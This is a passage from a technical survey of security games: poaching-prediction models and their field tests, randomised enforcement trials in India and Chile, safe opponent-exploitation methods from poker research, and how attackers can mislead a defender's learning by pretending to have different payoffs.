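Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, dealt with missed snares differently. They trained several models, leaving out "no poaching" results from cells that rangers had patrolled less than a certain amount, with a cut-off for each model, but keeping every find. They also estimated how uncertain each prediction was, and when planning patrols they multiplied a cell's expected finds by $1-\beta\nu$, where $\nu$ is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how cautious the plan should be. They report that this increases the detection of snares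 by an average of 30 per cent. But that figure comes from a computer comparison using the same uncertainty-adjusted score that the cautious plan was built to maximise, so the cautious plan was bound to do at least as well. A cautious plan also keeps rangers away from the cells they know least about, which makes the gaps in the records harder to fill.

WildFlow, a newer predictor that uses generative AI, starts from a simple model's prediction and adjusts it with a neural network that takes neighbouring cells into account (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI Against Poaching*). It also uses the result of each ranger visit separately, which helps to distinguish rare poaching from poor detection. If rangers detect half of all attacks and have found signs in a cell once, a second visit that month should find signs about half the time. If they detect only a tenth, the second visit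 should usually find nothing. The method is imperfect because rangers remove the snares they find, which changes what the next patrol can see.

WildFlow averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls National Park and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, on a measure of accuracy that equals 1 for perfect predictions. The best competing models scored 0.384 and 0.186. The gains are modest and come from tests on historical records from areas with a lot of known poaching. Kong and colleagues had planned field pilots but not yet run them. They trained on at most three years of records because changes in staffing, land use and the price of wildlife products make older data a poor guide, so a park can't overcome its shortage of data just by waiting.

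### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

INTERCEPT's field test lasted one month. Kar and colleagues chose two areas of Queen Elizabeth, each about nine square kilometres, that rangers had rarely patrolled and where the model predicted several attacks. The rangers found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares, ten antelope snares and one active snare. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a monthly average of 2.28 in and around the same areas from 2003 to 2015. Nineteen of the 25 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. The earlier average may be low partly because rangers had seldom looked there. Xu and colleagues later called the result inconclusive because the test had no control group.

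*Taking It for a Test Drive* (2017), by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, reports a larger test in the same park. For five months, rangers patrolled 27 areas of nine square kilometres each without knowing which ones the model rated as high risk. They recorded 15 snare sightings in the five high-risk areas and 4 in the 22 low-risk areas. Per kilometre walked, sightings were more than ten times as frequent in the high-risk areas.

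The result is less impressive when counted by area. Rangers found snares in only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. If the five areas with snares had been distributed at random among the 27, at least two would have been high-risk 22 per cent of the time. The high total of snares could therefore come from one or two places where poachers were very active.

Xu and colleagues then tested PAWS at Murchison Falls and at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom patrolled, divided them into three risk groups and again did not tell the rangers the ratings. The table shows the combined results of two trials at Murchison Falls (November 2017 to March 2018) and the results of the first trial at Srepok (December 2018 to January 2019).

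| Park and predicted risk | Cells with signs of poaching | Distance patrolled per cell | Cells with signs per 100 km patrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, high | 23 of 54 (43%) | 5.0 km | 8.6 |
| Murchison Falls, medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2.1 km | 10.4 |
| Murchison Falls, low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2.5 km | 5.2 |
| Srepok, high | 14 of 42 (33%) | 2.5 km | 13.5 |
| Srepok, medium | 5 of 40 (13%) | 2.8 km | 4.5 |
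| Srepok, low | 0 of 36 (0%) | 2.3 km | 0 |

At Murchison Falls, the share of cells with signs of poaching rose with the predicted risk, and the differences were statistically significant. But the rangers spent at least twice as much effort per cell in the high-risk group. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the rangers' judgement agreed with the model, but it also gave the rangers a better chance of finding snares there. Per kilometre, they found signs slightly more often in the medium-risk group. That measure is biased against heavily searched cells, since a cell counts only once however long the rangers search it. The fair comparison lies somewhere between the two columns, so these trials are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest.

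The Srepok results are much more convincing because the rangers spread their effort almost evenly. A second trial there, in February and March 2019, gave similar results, with signs of poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and no low-risk cells. The approach also seems to work in more than one kind of landscape, since Srepok has denser vegetation and fewer recorded attacks than the Ugandan parks, and its rangers travel by motorbike.

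During the first month at Srepok, the rangers removed more than a thousand snares, compared with two or three hundred in an average month. The predictions led them to places with many snares, though extra effort or unusually heavy poaching that month may also have raised the count. We can't infer from the count whether poaching fell. More confiscated snares could mean that rangers are searching better or that poachers are setting more, and fewer could mean that poachers have given up or have learned to hide their snares.

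The tests also provide little evidence of whether poachers adapted. They compared different places over a few months, and did not follow the same places long enough to see how poachers responded once rangers started turning up. To find out whether guided patrols reduce poaching, researchers would need to assign the patrols at random to some areas and not others, then count snares or animals in a separate survey. The survey would need to include the surrounding land, in case poachers had moved there.

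In these tests, the researchers gave rangers places to visit and compared what the rangers found there with the predicted risk. They did not compare a patrol plan based on game theory with any other plan. Sinha and colleagues showed that a model that predicts accurately under existing patrols can still lead to a bad defence. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) lists the interaction between PAWS's predictions and its game-theoretic model as future work.

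### Signs that poachers respond to patrols

Xu, Perrault and colleagues looked for adaptation in patrol records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls national parks between 2010 and 2016. Poachers and rangers rarely meet. Of 89,491 ranger observations in Queen Elizabeth, only 111 were direct sightings of poachers, and 54 of those led to arrests or fines. Poachers therefore probably learn about patrols mainly by finding their snares gone.

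The analysis estimates the odds that rangers find illegal activity in a cell from the cell's attractiveness, current patrol effort and earlier patrol effort. It has to account for current effort because rangers who search harder find more. With yearly data, one standard deviation more patrolling in the previous year was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of a find. With three-month periods in Queen Elizabeth, the reduction was about 7 per cent. Past finds had a larger effect, with one standard deviation more finds in the previous year associated with about 40 per cent lower odds.

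Illegal activity in the surrounding cells had the opposite effect. In Queen Elizabeth, when past finds in the neighbouring cells were one standard deviation higher, the odds of a find in the cell itself were roughly 50 per cent higher. Xu, Perrault and colleagues conclude that rangers deter poachers from one place and drive them to another nearby.

Some of these results have simpler explanations. A cell with unusually many finds one year will tend to return to its own average the next, which looks like deterrence even if no poacher has reacted. Poaching also clusters, so finds in neighbouring cells may just mean that a gang is working in the area. The estimates have no standard errors, and the yearly effects of current and past patrolling are identical to three decimal places in the two parks, which is odd given their different terrain and patrols. The results make it plausible that poachers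 move in response to patrols, but a randomised trial would be much stronger evidence.

### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues ran such a trial with drivers instead of poachers, working with the police in Rajasthan, in northern India. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, the researchers randomly chose 123 of 183 police stations to set up checkpoints with breath tests, while the other 60 received no new instructions or resources. At some of the chosen stations, police always used the best location, and at others they rotated among three. The researchers also randomly varied how intense the crackdown was.

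Like any fixed schedule, a fixed checkpoint is predictable, so a drunk driver who knows where it is can take another road at no risk. If the police divide their time equally among three roads and drivers can't tell which comes next, a driver on any of those roads has a one-in-three chance of meeting them. A fixed checkpoint at the best location catches more people at first, but the advantage disappears as drivers learn where it is.

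Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. According to Banerjee's 2017 registry entry for the trial, these reductions cover the two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it. Accidents and deaths measure success better than arrests, which can rise simply because the police search harder. The non-significant result does not prove that fixed checkpoints did nothing, but Banerjee and colleagues also found clear evidence that drivers learned about the crackdown and changed their behaviour. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers* describes how drivers could avoid a fixed checkpoint by taking other routes, which no longer worked well once the checkpoints moved.

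To explain the results, Banerjee and colleagues used a *multi-armed bandit* model, named after a gambler who has to play several slot machines to find out which pays best. In the model, drivers similarly learn the risk on each road from experience. The researchers estimated how quickly drivers learned, then simulated other ways of using the police. In the best policy, half of the checks were on roads that had less drink-driving to begin with. Those checks catch fewer people, but without them drunk drivers could use these roads to avoid the police.

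The trial also shows how much a schedule depends on the people who carry it out. Chicago Policy Review reports that teams from the Police Lines, a separate police force, were better at reaching the checkpoints and staying for the assigned time. Security game calculations usually assume that guards will follow the schedule.

### Fish inspections in Chile

In *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak ran a randomised trial among market vendors who sold illegal fish in Chile, varying how predictable and how frequent inspections were. Vendors can behave differently in front of an inspector, so the researchers also sent mystery shoppers, who posed as ordinary customers, to track them daily. The shoppers provided a measure of illegal sales that did not depend on inspectors catching anyone, which the poaching studies lack.

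Inspections on an unpredictable schedule reduced illegal sales more than those on a predictable one. Frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones. According to the 2019 version of Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's study, the extra visits were meant to stop vendors from moving their illegal sales to other days or markets, but they helped vendors learn faster and cheat more effectively. Vendors hid their sales and found other ways to avoid fines, and the order in which they adopted these tactics fitted a model of learning.

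In a basic security game, the attacker can only choose where to strike, so the attacker can learn nothing from an extra guard except where the guards are. A fish vendor, by contrast, can stay at the same stall and invent a new way to sell. Each inspection therefore raises the risk of a fine but also gives the vendor practice at avoiding one. Quantal response (QR) and SUQR do not account for this practice.

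Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested an information campaign aimed at consumers. It achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign because it was easier to run. Such a campaign may also be harder to evade, since hiding fish from inspectors does not help a vendor whose customers no longer want it.

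Both trials tested unpredictable enforcement, and neither used a fitted attacker model such as QR or SUQR to choose where the police or inspectors should go. Banerjee and colleagues did fit a model of learning, but they used it after the trial to simulate policies that the police had not tried. The trials support the basic argument for randomised protection, and they show that offenders can learn an enforcement pattern quickly enough to undermine it. They did not test whether a schedule based on predicted behaviour would have done better than a simple random one.

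### Airports and ports

Drink-driving and illegal fish sales happen often enough to measure within a few months, but terrorist attacks on any one airport or port are too rare for that. Suppose a port is attacked once every 20 years on average. Without any improvement in security, it has a 78 per cent chance of going five years without an attack. If a new patrol schedule halves the risk, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Five years without an attack are therefore almost as likely if the schedule does nothing as if it halves the risk.

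Pooling data from several ports helps only slowly. The ports would need a combined total of about 60 years without an attack before the old attack rate looked implausible at the usual 5 per cent level. Even if the new schedule had halved the risk, the chance of no attacks in those 60 years would be only 22 per cent. By then, the attackers and the threats they pose would probably have changed as well.

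Agencies can measure how many checks officers carry out, whether they keep to the schedule and how predictable it is. These measures can reveal a badly run defence, but they don't show whether it deterred any attacks or whether the model of the attacker was right. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) calls field evaluation of the deployed systems "a major open challenge" before a large trial on the Los Angeles Metro. Fare evasion is common enough to count, so it offers a more practical test, although the number of people caught has the same weakness as the number of snares found.

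More recent evidence is scarce. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that researchers have recently published little on random strategies for physical security. It also questions whether announcing a random strategy helps at such venues, because any visitor could become a threat at any time. Someone who attacks on impulse has had no chance to study the guards.

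## How far can a defender trust its model before it becomes exploitable?

Attack records are often too thin to confirm a model of the attacker, so a defender has to decide how much to stake on a prediction that may be wrong. The amount at stake is the defence's *exploitability*, which is how much it can lose, compared with the safe value, to an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. If the defender knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs, the safe value is the maximin result *v*, and the opponent to fear is the one who does the most damage:

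$$ex(c) = v - \min_i u^d(c,i)$$

Most research on this question uses poker, where opponents must infer a player's strategy from the hands they see. In a security game, the attacker already knows how likely each target is to be protected, so they can exploit a weak defence from the first day.

Take the two-target game again, with one guard and a loss of 1 for each successful attack. The defender does not know the attacker's payoffs but has records in which 90 per cent of attacks fell on A. If the guard covers A with probability *c* and attackers keep to those proportions, the defender expects

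$$-0.9(1-c) - 0.1c = -0.9 + 0.8c$$

More coverage of A always improves this result, so the best response to the records is to keep the guard at A permanently. But whenever *c* is at least 1/2, an attacker can limit the defender's payoff to −*c* by attacking B.

| Coverage of A | Result if 90% of attacks fall on A | Result if the attacker goes to B | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
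| 0.75 | −0.3 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Trusting the records completely gains 0.4 over maximin if they predict future attacks and loses 0.5 if the attacker exploits that trust. The best response would still always guard A if only 51 per cent of past attacks had fallen there, gaining 0.01 while risking the same loss of 0.5. A small sample also makes the gain uncertain. If the 90 per cent comes from nine attacks out of ten, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 56 per cent to nearly 100. At the lower end, always guarding A gains only about 0.06.

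A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can rely on its model up to a point without added risk. With the earlier payoffs, 3 at A and 1 at B, a perfectly rational attacker prefers A as long as *c* is below 3/4, so extra coverage of A helps against both this attacker and the one in the records. At a coverage of 0.74, the defender expects −0.26 from the rational attacker and −0.31 from the 90 per cent attacker, both better than maximin. Only coverage beyond 3/4 is a gamble. Stopping a little short of 3/4 also allows for error in the estimated payoffs. A defender who stops at 0.70 is safe unless B is worth more than about 1.29 to the attacker.

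### Brittle counter-strategies

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly best responses can fail in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven poker programs, they recorded hands (typically five million), counted how often the program folded, called or raised in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. Each best response then played the program it was built to beat, the other six, and a program close to equilibrium. They measured winnings in millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

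Every counter-strategy beat the program it was designed for, but most lost to nearly all the other programs. The one designed for PsOpti4 won 137 millibets per hand against it but lost between 85 and 231 against each of the other seven. Even a slight change in the opponent reduced the winnings. Two of the programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it ran, but the counter-strategy designed for the first won 30 per cent less against the second than one designed for the second did.

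### Capping the loss

The simplest protection is a limit on exploitability. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy *ε-safe* if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the safe value. The player chooses the ε-safe strategy with the highest expected payoff under the model. In the two-target game, this means covering A with probability 1/2 + ε. With ε at 0.1, the defender's expected payoff is −0.42 if the records are right and −0.6 at worst.

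A fixed limit wastes a good model if it is small, and if it is large, an attacker who understands the defence can collect the full amount every time. McCracken and Bowling therefore proposed an algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, that adjusts the limit after every round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + u^d(c_t, i_t) - v$$

Here $i_t$ is the target attacked in round *t*. The last two terms measure how far the defence's payoff exceeded the safe value, averaged over the guard's possible positions. The function *f* is an allowance that shrinks over time. It was set to β/*t*, where β is the gap between the safe value and the worst possible payoff.

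In the two-target game β is 1/2, so the limit starts at 0.5 and the defender can guard A full time. If the first attack is on B, the defender gets −1, half a point below the safe value, and the limit becomes 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. Coverage of A then drops to 0.75. If the second attack is also on B, the defender loses another quarter of a point and the limit falls to 0.17. If attacks fall on A instead, the limit rises and the defender can keep trusting the records.

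Against an attacker who always does the most damage, the limit in each round equals that round's allowance, so the total loss is at most the sum of the allowances. For 1,000 attacks in this game, that sum is about 3.7 points, or less than 0.004 per attack. The sum keeps growing, but slowly enough that the long-run average result is at least the safe value.

McCracken and Bowling tested the algorithm on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. A player who chose at random, which is the safe strategy, had come only 20th of 25. With the algorithm added, 15 programs scored significantly better and none significantly worse. The weakest program's score rose from −19,674 to 101, while the winner's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. One mid-table program's losses to the winner fell from 519 points per match to 14, and it still beat the weak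 programs as heavily as before. The algorithm occasionally reduced a program's winnings, in one case from 803 to 279 against the weakest opponent.

### Restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly takes too much computation in a game as large as poker. Johanson and colleagues found an indirect method, the *restricted Nash response*. They change the rules so that the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely, then find the equilibrium of the changed game. This gives an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and the best response to the model when *p* is 1.

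They proved that no other strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model. When the opponent is free, it does as much damage as possible, so the player is maximising

$$p \times (\text{result against the model}) + (1-p) \times (\text{worst possible result})$$

A strategy that was at least as safe and did better against the model would have a higher total, so the player would already have chosen it.

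For the two-target game with unknown payoffs and *c* at least 1/2, the total is $p(-0.9+0.8c) - (1-p)c$. It rises with *c* if *p* is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent, and falls if *p* is below, so no intermediate value of *c* does better than both extremes. The defender should therefore use maximin when less than 56 per cent confident in the records, and guard A permanently when more confident than that.

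Larger games do offer compromises that can capture much of the gain with little of the exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, studied Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly. Against an opponent who called too often, and with a perfect model of that opponent, setting *p* = 0.5 achieved 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of the best response's exploitability.

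In full Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose *p* so that each counter-strategy had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand in the simplified game. The results for two of the intended opponents, A60 (a failed experiment with enormous weaknesses) and PsOpti4 (a respectable program), show the trade-off.

| Intended opponent and strategy | Winnings against that opponent | Average against the other seven programs |
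|---|---|---|
| A60: best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60: restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A60: near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| PsOpti4: best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4: restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti4: near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |

The restricted responses still did worse than equilibrium play against the other programs, so they are worth using only if the intended opponent is likely enough to appear. If the opponent is either PsOpti4 or one of the other seven programs, with those seven equally likely, the restricted response does best on average when the chance of meeting PsOpti4 is between about 31 and 80 per cent. Below that range equilibrium play is better, and above it the full best response is. For A60, the range is only 8 to 23 per cent, because exploiting its mistakes gains so much that even a modest chance of meeting it justifies a large risk.

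Johanson and colleagues also built a program that switched among four counter-strategies according to how well each was doing. When the counter-strategies were restricted responses, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did, even against two competition programs it had never seen. It did poorly against those two when the counter-strategies were best responses.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

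Using a single *p* means trusting every part of the model equally, which can backfire. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) modelled an over-aggressive poker program called Orange and tested restricted responses against both the model and Orange itself. As *p* rose, winnings against the model kept growing, but winnings against the real Orange eventually fell. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising *p* made the counter-strategy both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting Orange.

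The source of the records mattered too. A million games of Orange playing against itself were useless, because Orange never entered many of the situations that a different opponent would create. In those situations the model defaulted to predicting that Orange would call. The records were useful only when Orange played a program that never folded, which forced it into a wide range of situations. A park that always patrols the same valleys has a similar gap in its records.

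Their solution, the *data-biased response*, gives each situation its own probability that the opponent must follow the model. One of the rules they tested sets it to

$$P_{max}\,\frac{n}{s+n}$$

where *n* is the number of observations in that situation, *s* controls how quickly confidence grows, and $P_{max}$ caps it. Where there are no observations, the player prepares for the worst instead of relying on a guess. This rule also has a Bayesian justification. It finds the strategy with the best worst case over a whole set of prior beliefs about the opponent, each carrying no more weight than *s* observations.

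The data-biased responses worked when they were built from records of Orange playing itself. With just 100 or 1,000 games, they gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, as long as $P_{max}$ was below 1. Johanson and Bowling also tried trusting the model in any situation observed at least once. This removed the guesses about unobserved situations, but the responses still overfitted, so part of the problem was frequencies based on a handful of observations.

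In the two-target game, confidence under this rule passes the critical 5/9 when *n* exceeds 1.25*s*. A defender who sets *s* to 20 would play maximin for the first 25 attacks, then move the guard to A if about 90 per cent of them had fallen there. The rule's weakness for security use is that it gives old observations as much weight as new ones. After a thousand attacks by last year's poachers, the defender would have nearly full confidence in the model even if different people are setting the snares this year.

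### Risking only what the attacker has given away

Even a small ε adds up if the attacker collects it every round. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that a player can exploit an opponent without risking any of the value that equilibrium play guarantees over the whole series of games, if the opponent makes mistakes called *gifts*. A gift is a choice that gives the player more than equilibrium play guarantees, even when the player is only playing an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that safe exploitation was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

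The player keeps a running total *k* of gifts, starting at zero. After each round, it adds the expected payoff of its strategy against what the opponent did, minus the safe value. It uses the expected payoff to exclude luck, since an attacker caught by a guard who happened to be in the right place may have made no mistake. In games with hidden cards, the player assumes the least favourable explanation that fits what it saw. It deviates from equilibrium only as far as *k* can cover the possible loss.

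The 90 per cent attacker never gives the defender a gift. With half coverage on each target, the defender gets −1/2 from every attack, so *k* stays at zero and safe exploitation never begins. This changes if there is also a minor target, C, where the defender loses only 0.2 from a successful attack. The maximin strategy still splits the guard between A and B, so an attack on C gives the defender −0.2. That is 0.3 better than the safe value, so *k* rises to 0.3, and the defender can now raise coverage of A to 0.8. If the next attack hits B, the defender gets −0.8 and *k* returns to zero. The defender has then lost 1 point over the two attacks, which is the total that maximin guarantees for two rounds.

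One version of the algorithm waits until *k* is large enough to allow the full best response, which would take two attacks on C. This is cautious, but it avoids partial deviations that gain little. All versions need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for very large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst-case result of whatever strategy the player starts with. Suppose a defender's existing schedule covers A with probability 0.6, giving it a worst case of −0.6. Every attack on A then counts as a gift of 0.2. The defender can exploit more often only because its guarantee is weaker.

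*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) showed that in games without gifts, a player can learn from play while risking only a small fixed loss. The player mostly uses the maximin strategy and gives a tiny weight to a learning algorithm that shifts towards whatever has worked. When it estimates that maximin is doing poorly compared with the alternatives, it doubles the weight and restarts the learning. In expectation, the first phase can lose at most 1 point compared with maximin, and by the time it ends the player has gained at least 1. The second phase can lose at most 2 and ends after a gain of at least 2. These amounts double with each phase, so past gains always cover all but one point of the possible loss.

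Against an opponent with a fixed weakness, the winnings eventually grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms have no such guarantee. The basic theorem requires the maximin strategy to use every action, so that the player sometimes tries each one. With the constants in Müller and colleagues' proof, the theorem guarantees a profit against the 90 per cent attacker only after roughly ten thousand attacks, though the algorithm may do better in practice. A park with several hundred recorded attacks a year would need more than a decade to reach that number, which is too long to wait.

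### Being taught and then exploited

An attacker who knows how the defender learns can shape the defender's model with some attacks and exploit it with later ones. McCracken and Bowling point out that an opponent who can predict a modeller's reaction to a given history knows exactly how to beat it. Suppose the defender refits its model after every ten attacks, using only those ten, and plays the best response to it. The attacker hits A ten times, and the guard moves to A. The attacker then hits B ten times without meeting the guard, the guard moves to B, and the attacker returns to A. After the first ten attacks, every attack succeeds. Although the defender's records are accurate, it loses 1 each time, twice as much as with maximin.

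Keeping more data slows the cycle but does not remove the danger. *Robust Online Learning with Private Information* (2025) shows a similar problem in economic bargaining, where an adaptive opponent can take nearly all the gains from trade when the learner uses any of several standard algorithms.

At half coverage, an attack on A does as much damage as an attack on B, so the attacker can build up a misleading record without losing anything. Once the defender acts on that record and moves the guard to A, each further attack there fails. The gift rule uses this difference by ignoring how regular the attacks look and counting only how much the attacker has given up. An attacker who wants to draw the defender away from maximin must therefore first give up at least as much as it can later take back.

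Li and Huang tested this kind of deception. Their program tracks how often the opponent takes each action and treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when a confidence interval lies clearly outside the equilibrium range. It builds a model from the end of the interval nearest equilibrium, which is the smallest deviation consistent with the data, and computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. The program calculates the exploitability of each complete strategy before using it and rejects any whose exploitability exceeds a set budget. A bad model can therefore reduce winnings, but the expected loss stays within the budget.

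In the test, the opponent first made many small mistakes, then switched to the best possible reply once the program had begun to exploit them. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without a budget, the same program lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, and more than 3 on some hands. The budget protected the program, since the opponent's early mistakes had misled the detector in both versions.

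The main experiment used 24 flawed opponents in Leduc hold'em, 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand:

| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Highest exploitability of any strategy used |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Data-biased response with fixed *p* = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |

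The coin flip gained slightly more but was nearly 14 times over the limit, because half the time it played a best response with all its weaknesses. The program's automatic choice of *p* added little to the average gain compared with the fixed setting, but the program checks the limit before playing, while the fixed setting only happened to stay under it. This safety reduced the gain, and the program captured less than a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have won.

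Much of the shortfall comes from waiting for evidence. If an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, confirming the difference takes around a thousand observations. Among the 12 opponents that made small mistakes throughout their play, the program found something to exploit in one after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000. The budget also applies to each hand separately and, unlike the gift rule, doesn't limit the total loss, so an opponent who knew the strategy could in principle collect 0.15 every hand.

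Other recent programs rely on training instead of a guarantee. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program against a varied pool of weak opponents and let it consult earlier hands. It exploited weak play, including by opponents unlike those in training, and did no worse than before against equilibrium opponents. That last result is reassuring about ordinary play, but it doesn't test safety, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't try to find the program's weaknesses. In the two-target game, for example, if an attacker hits each target half the time, the defender gets −1/2 at any coverage, even with the guard permanently at A.

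### When the payoffs are not exactly opposed

Poker is zero-sum, so an opponent who maximises its own payoff also does the most damage to the other player. Johanson et al.'s theorem and Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms are both stated for two-player zero-sum games, but most security games, including Kar et al.'s poaching game, are not zero-sum.

A defender can still use these methods by assuming the attacker wants only to do harm. The safety guarantees then hold, because they depend on the defender's own payoffs and not on what the attacker actually wants. Safe Policy Selection works this way unchanged, and Müller and colleagues' result also holds well beyond zero-sum games. But the safe value is then the maximin value. In the two-target game this is −1/2, whereas a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs and faced a rational attacker could get close to −1/4.

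*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a way to use knowledge of the attacker's payoffs. As in a restricted Nash response, each opponent follows the model with some probability, but otherwise it plays the best response for its own payoffs. In the two-target game with attacker payoffs of 3 and 1, the defender covers A just under 3/4 of the time until its confidence in the 90 per cent record passes about 79 per cent, when guarding A permanently becomes worthwhile. When the payoffs were unknown, the defender switched from one extreme to the other at 56 per cent confidence.

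Gifts are harder to interpret when payoffs differ. At a coverage of 0.74, a rational attacker chooses A. An attacker who mistakenly chooses B loses only 0.04, but the defender loses an extra 0.48. MATCH limits this imbalance. A defender must therefore measure gifts by its own payoffs and not assume it gained whatever the attacker lost.

How much the attacker loses on a decoy also matters. A poacher can set a few snares he doesn't mind losing in poor hunting ground, so that rangers take more risks elsewhere, and then go after an elephant. If the defender has valued every loss correctly, the running total still ensures that it does no worse than maximin in expectation. But the total lets many small gains offset one large loss, and the managers of a park with a few surviving rhinos may not accept that trade.

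Kar and colleagues object that work on ε-safe and restricted responses doesn't account for human psychology or the heavy early losses in repeated security games. The first criticism applies fairly to the poker experiments, in which all the opponents were programs, but the methods work with any opponent model, so a defender could use one fitted to people. The second criticism seems less fair, since a cap on exploitability rules out plans that leave well-stocked cells open because of one round of data.

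Quantal response (QR) suits this framework because it predicts that attacks will shift when the coverage changes. A defender who plans for a QR attacker with λ = 10 covers A with probability 0.68, so the exploitability is 0.18. A defender who assumes that 90 per cent of attacks always fall on A covers A all the time, and the exploitability is 0.5. Both models could fit records from a period when the coverage never changed, but a defender who wrongly assumes QR loses less.

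A restricted Nash response models the attacker as a fixed list of probabilities, which keeps the changed game easy to solve. A QR attacker's probabilities depend on the coverages, which makes the problem non-convex again. Games with many successive moves are also harder to solve because they are far larger than games with a single choice of target. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) handle the size by searching only a limited number of moves ahead and using an opponent model in that search to approximate either a best response or a more robust one. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) presents an algorithm that does not need opposed payoffs and names security games as a possible use. The algorithm responds to the average of the strategies the opponent might be using, weighted by how likely each one is. This is a best response to a model, so it would need one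 of the limits above before a defender could safely rely on it.

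## How can an attacker mislead a defender that learns?

A defender can limit how much it relies on a model of the attacker, but the model's data still comes from the attacker. An attacker who understands this can choose some attacks to influence what the defender learns. The simplest method is *imitative deception*, in which the attacker consistently behaves like a different attacker type so that the defender learns the wrong payoffs.

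### Pretending to want something else

In the two-target game, the attacker doubles its expected payoff by acting as though A were worth 1 instead of 3. The defender can try to learn the attacker's payoffs by varying the guard's time at each target and finding the coverage of A at which the attacker switches to B. An honest attacker switches at 3/4, which shows that A is worth three times as much as B. An attacker acting as though A were worth 1 switches at 1/2, so the two targets look equally valuable.

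The attacker could also tell a smaller or a larger lie:

| Pretended value of A | Coverage of A | Target attacked | Attacker's true payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the truth) | 0.75 | A | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | A | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | B | 0.33 | −0.33 |

Going below 1 backfires, because the defender would then prefer an attack on B. The defender puts most of its coverage on B but leaves it just attractive enough to draw the attack, and an attacker who keeps up the pretence has to attack B.

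The best lie in the table leads the defender to play its maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues proved that if the attacker can pretend to have any payoffs, one of its best lies has this effect, whatever its true payoffs are. Nguyen and Xu (2019) proved the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. The defender could have worked out its maximin strategy from its own payoffs alone, so it gains nothing by learning.

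The proof starts from what an optimal defence looks like. Coverage is wasted on a target that the attacker doesn't want, so at a strong Stackelberg equilibrium every protected target must be one of the attacker's best responses. The tie-breaking rule then sends the attack to whichever of these targets is best for the defender. The defender's payoff at the attacked target is therefore at least as high as at any other protected target. Nguyen and Xu showed that this is almost the only restriction on the liar. With suitable false payoffs, the attacker can bring about any coverages and any attacked target that meet this condition, provided that the coverages use all the guards. (The theorem also covers games with so many guards that one target is always protected.)

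Now suppose the attacker tries to get the coverage of its favourite target so low that the defender's payoff there is below the maximin value $\bar u$. Every other protected target must then give the defender a payoff below $\bar u$ too, which means less coverage than under maximin. Adding up the coverages, some guards would be idle, and an optimal defence does not leave guards idle. The lowest coverage that any lie can achieve at target *i* is therefore

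$$z_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\bar u - p_i^d}{r_i^d - p_i^d}\right\}$$

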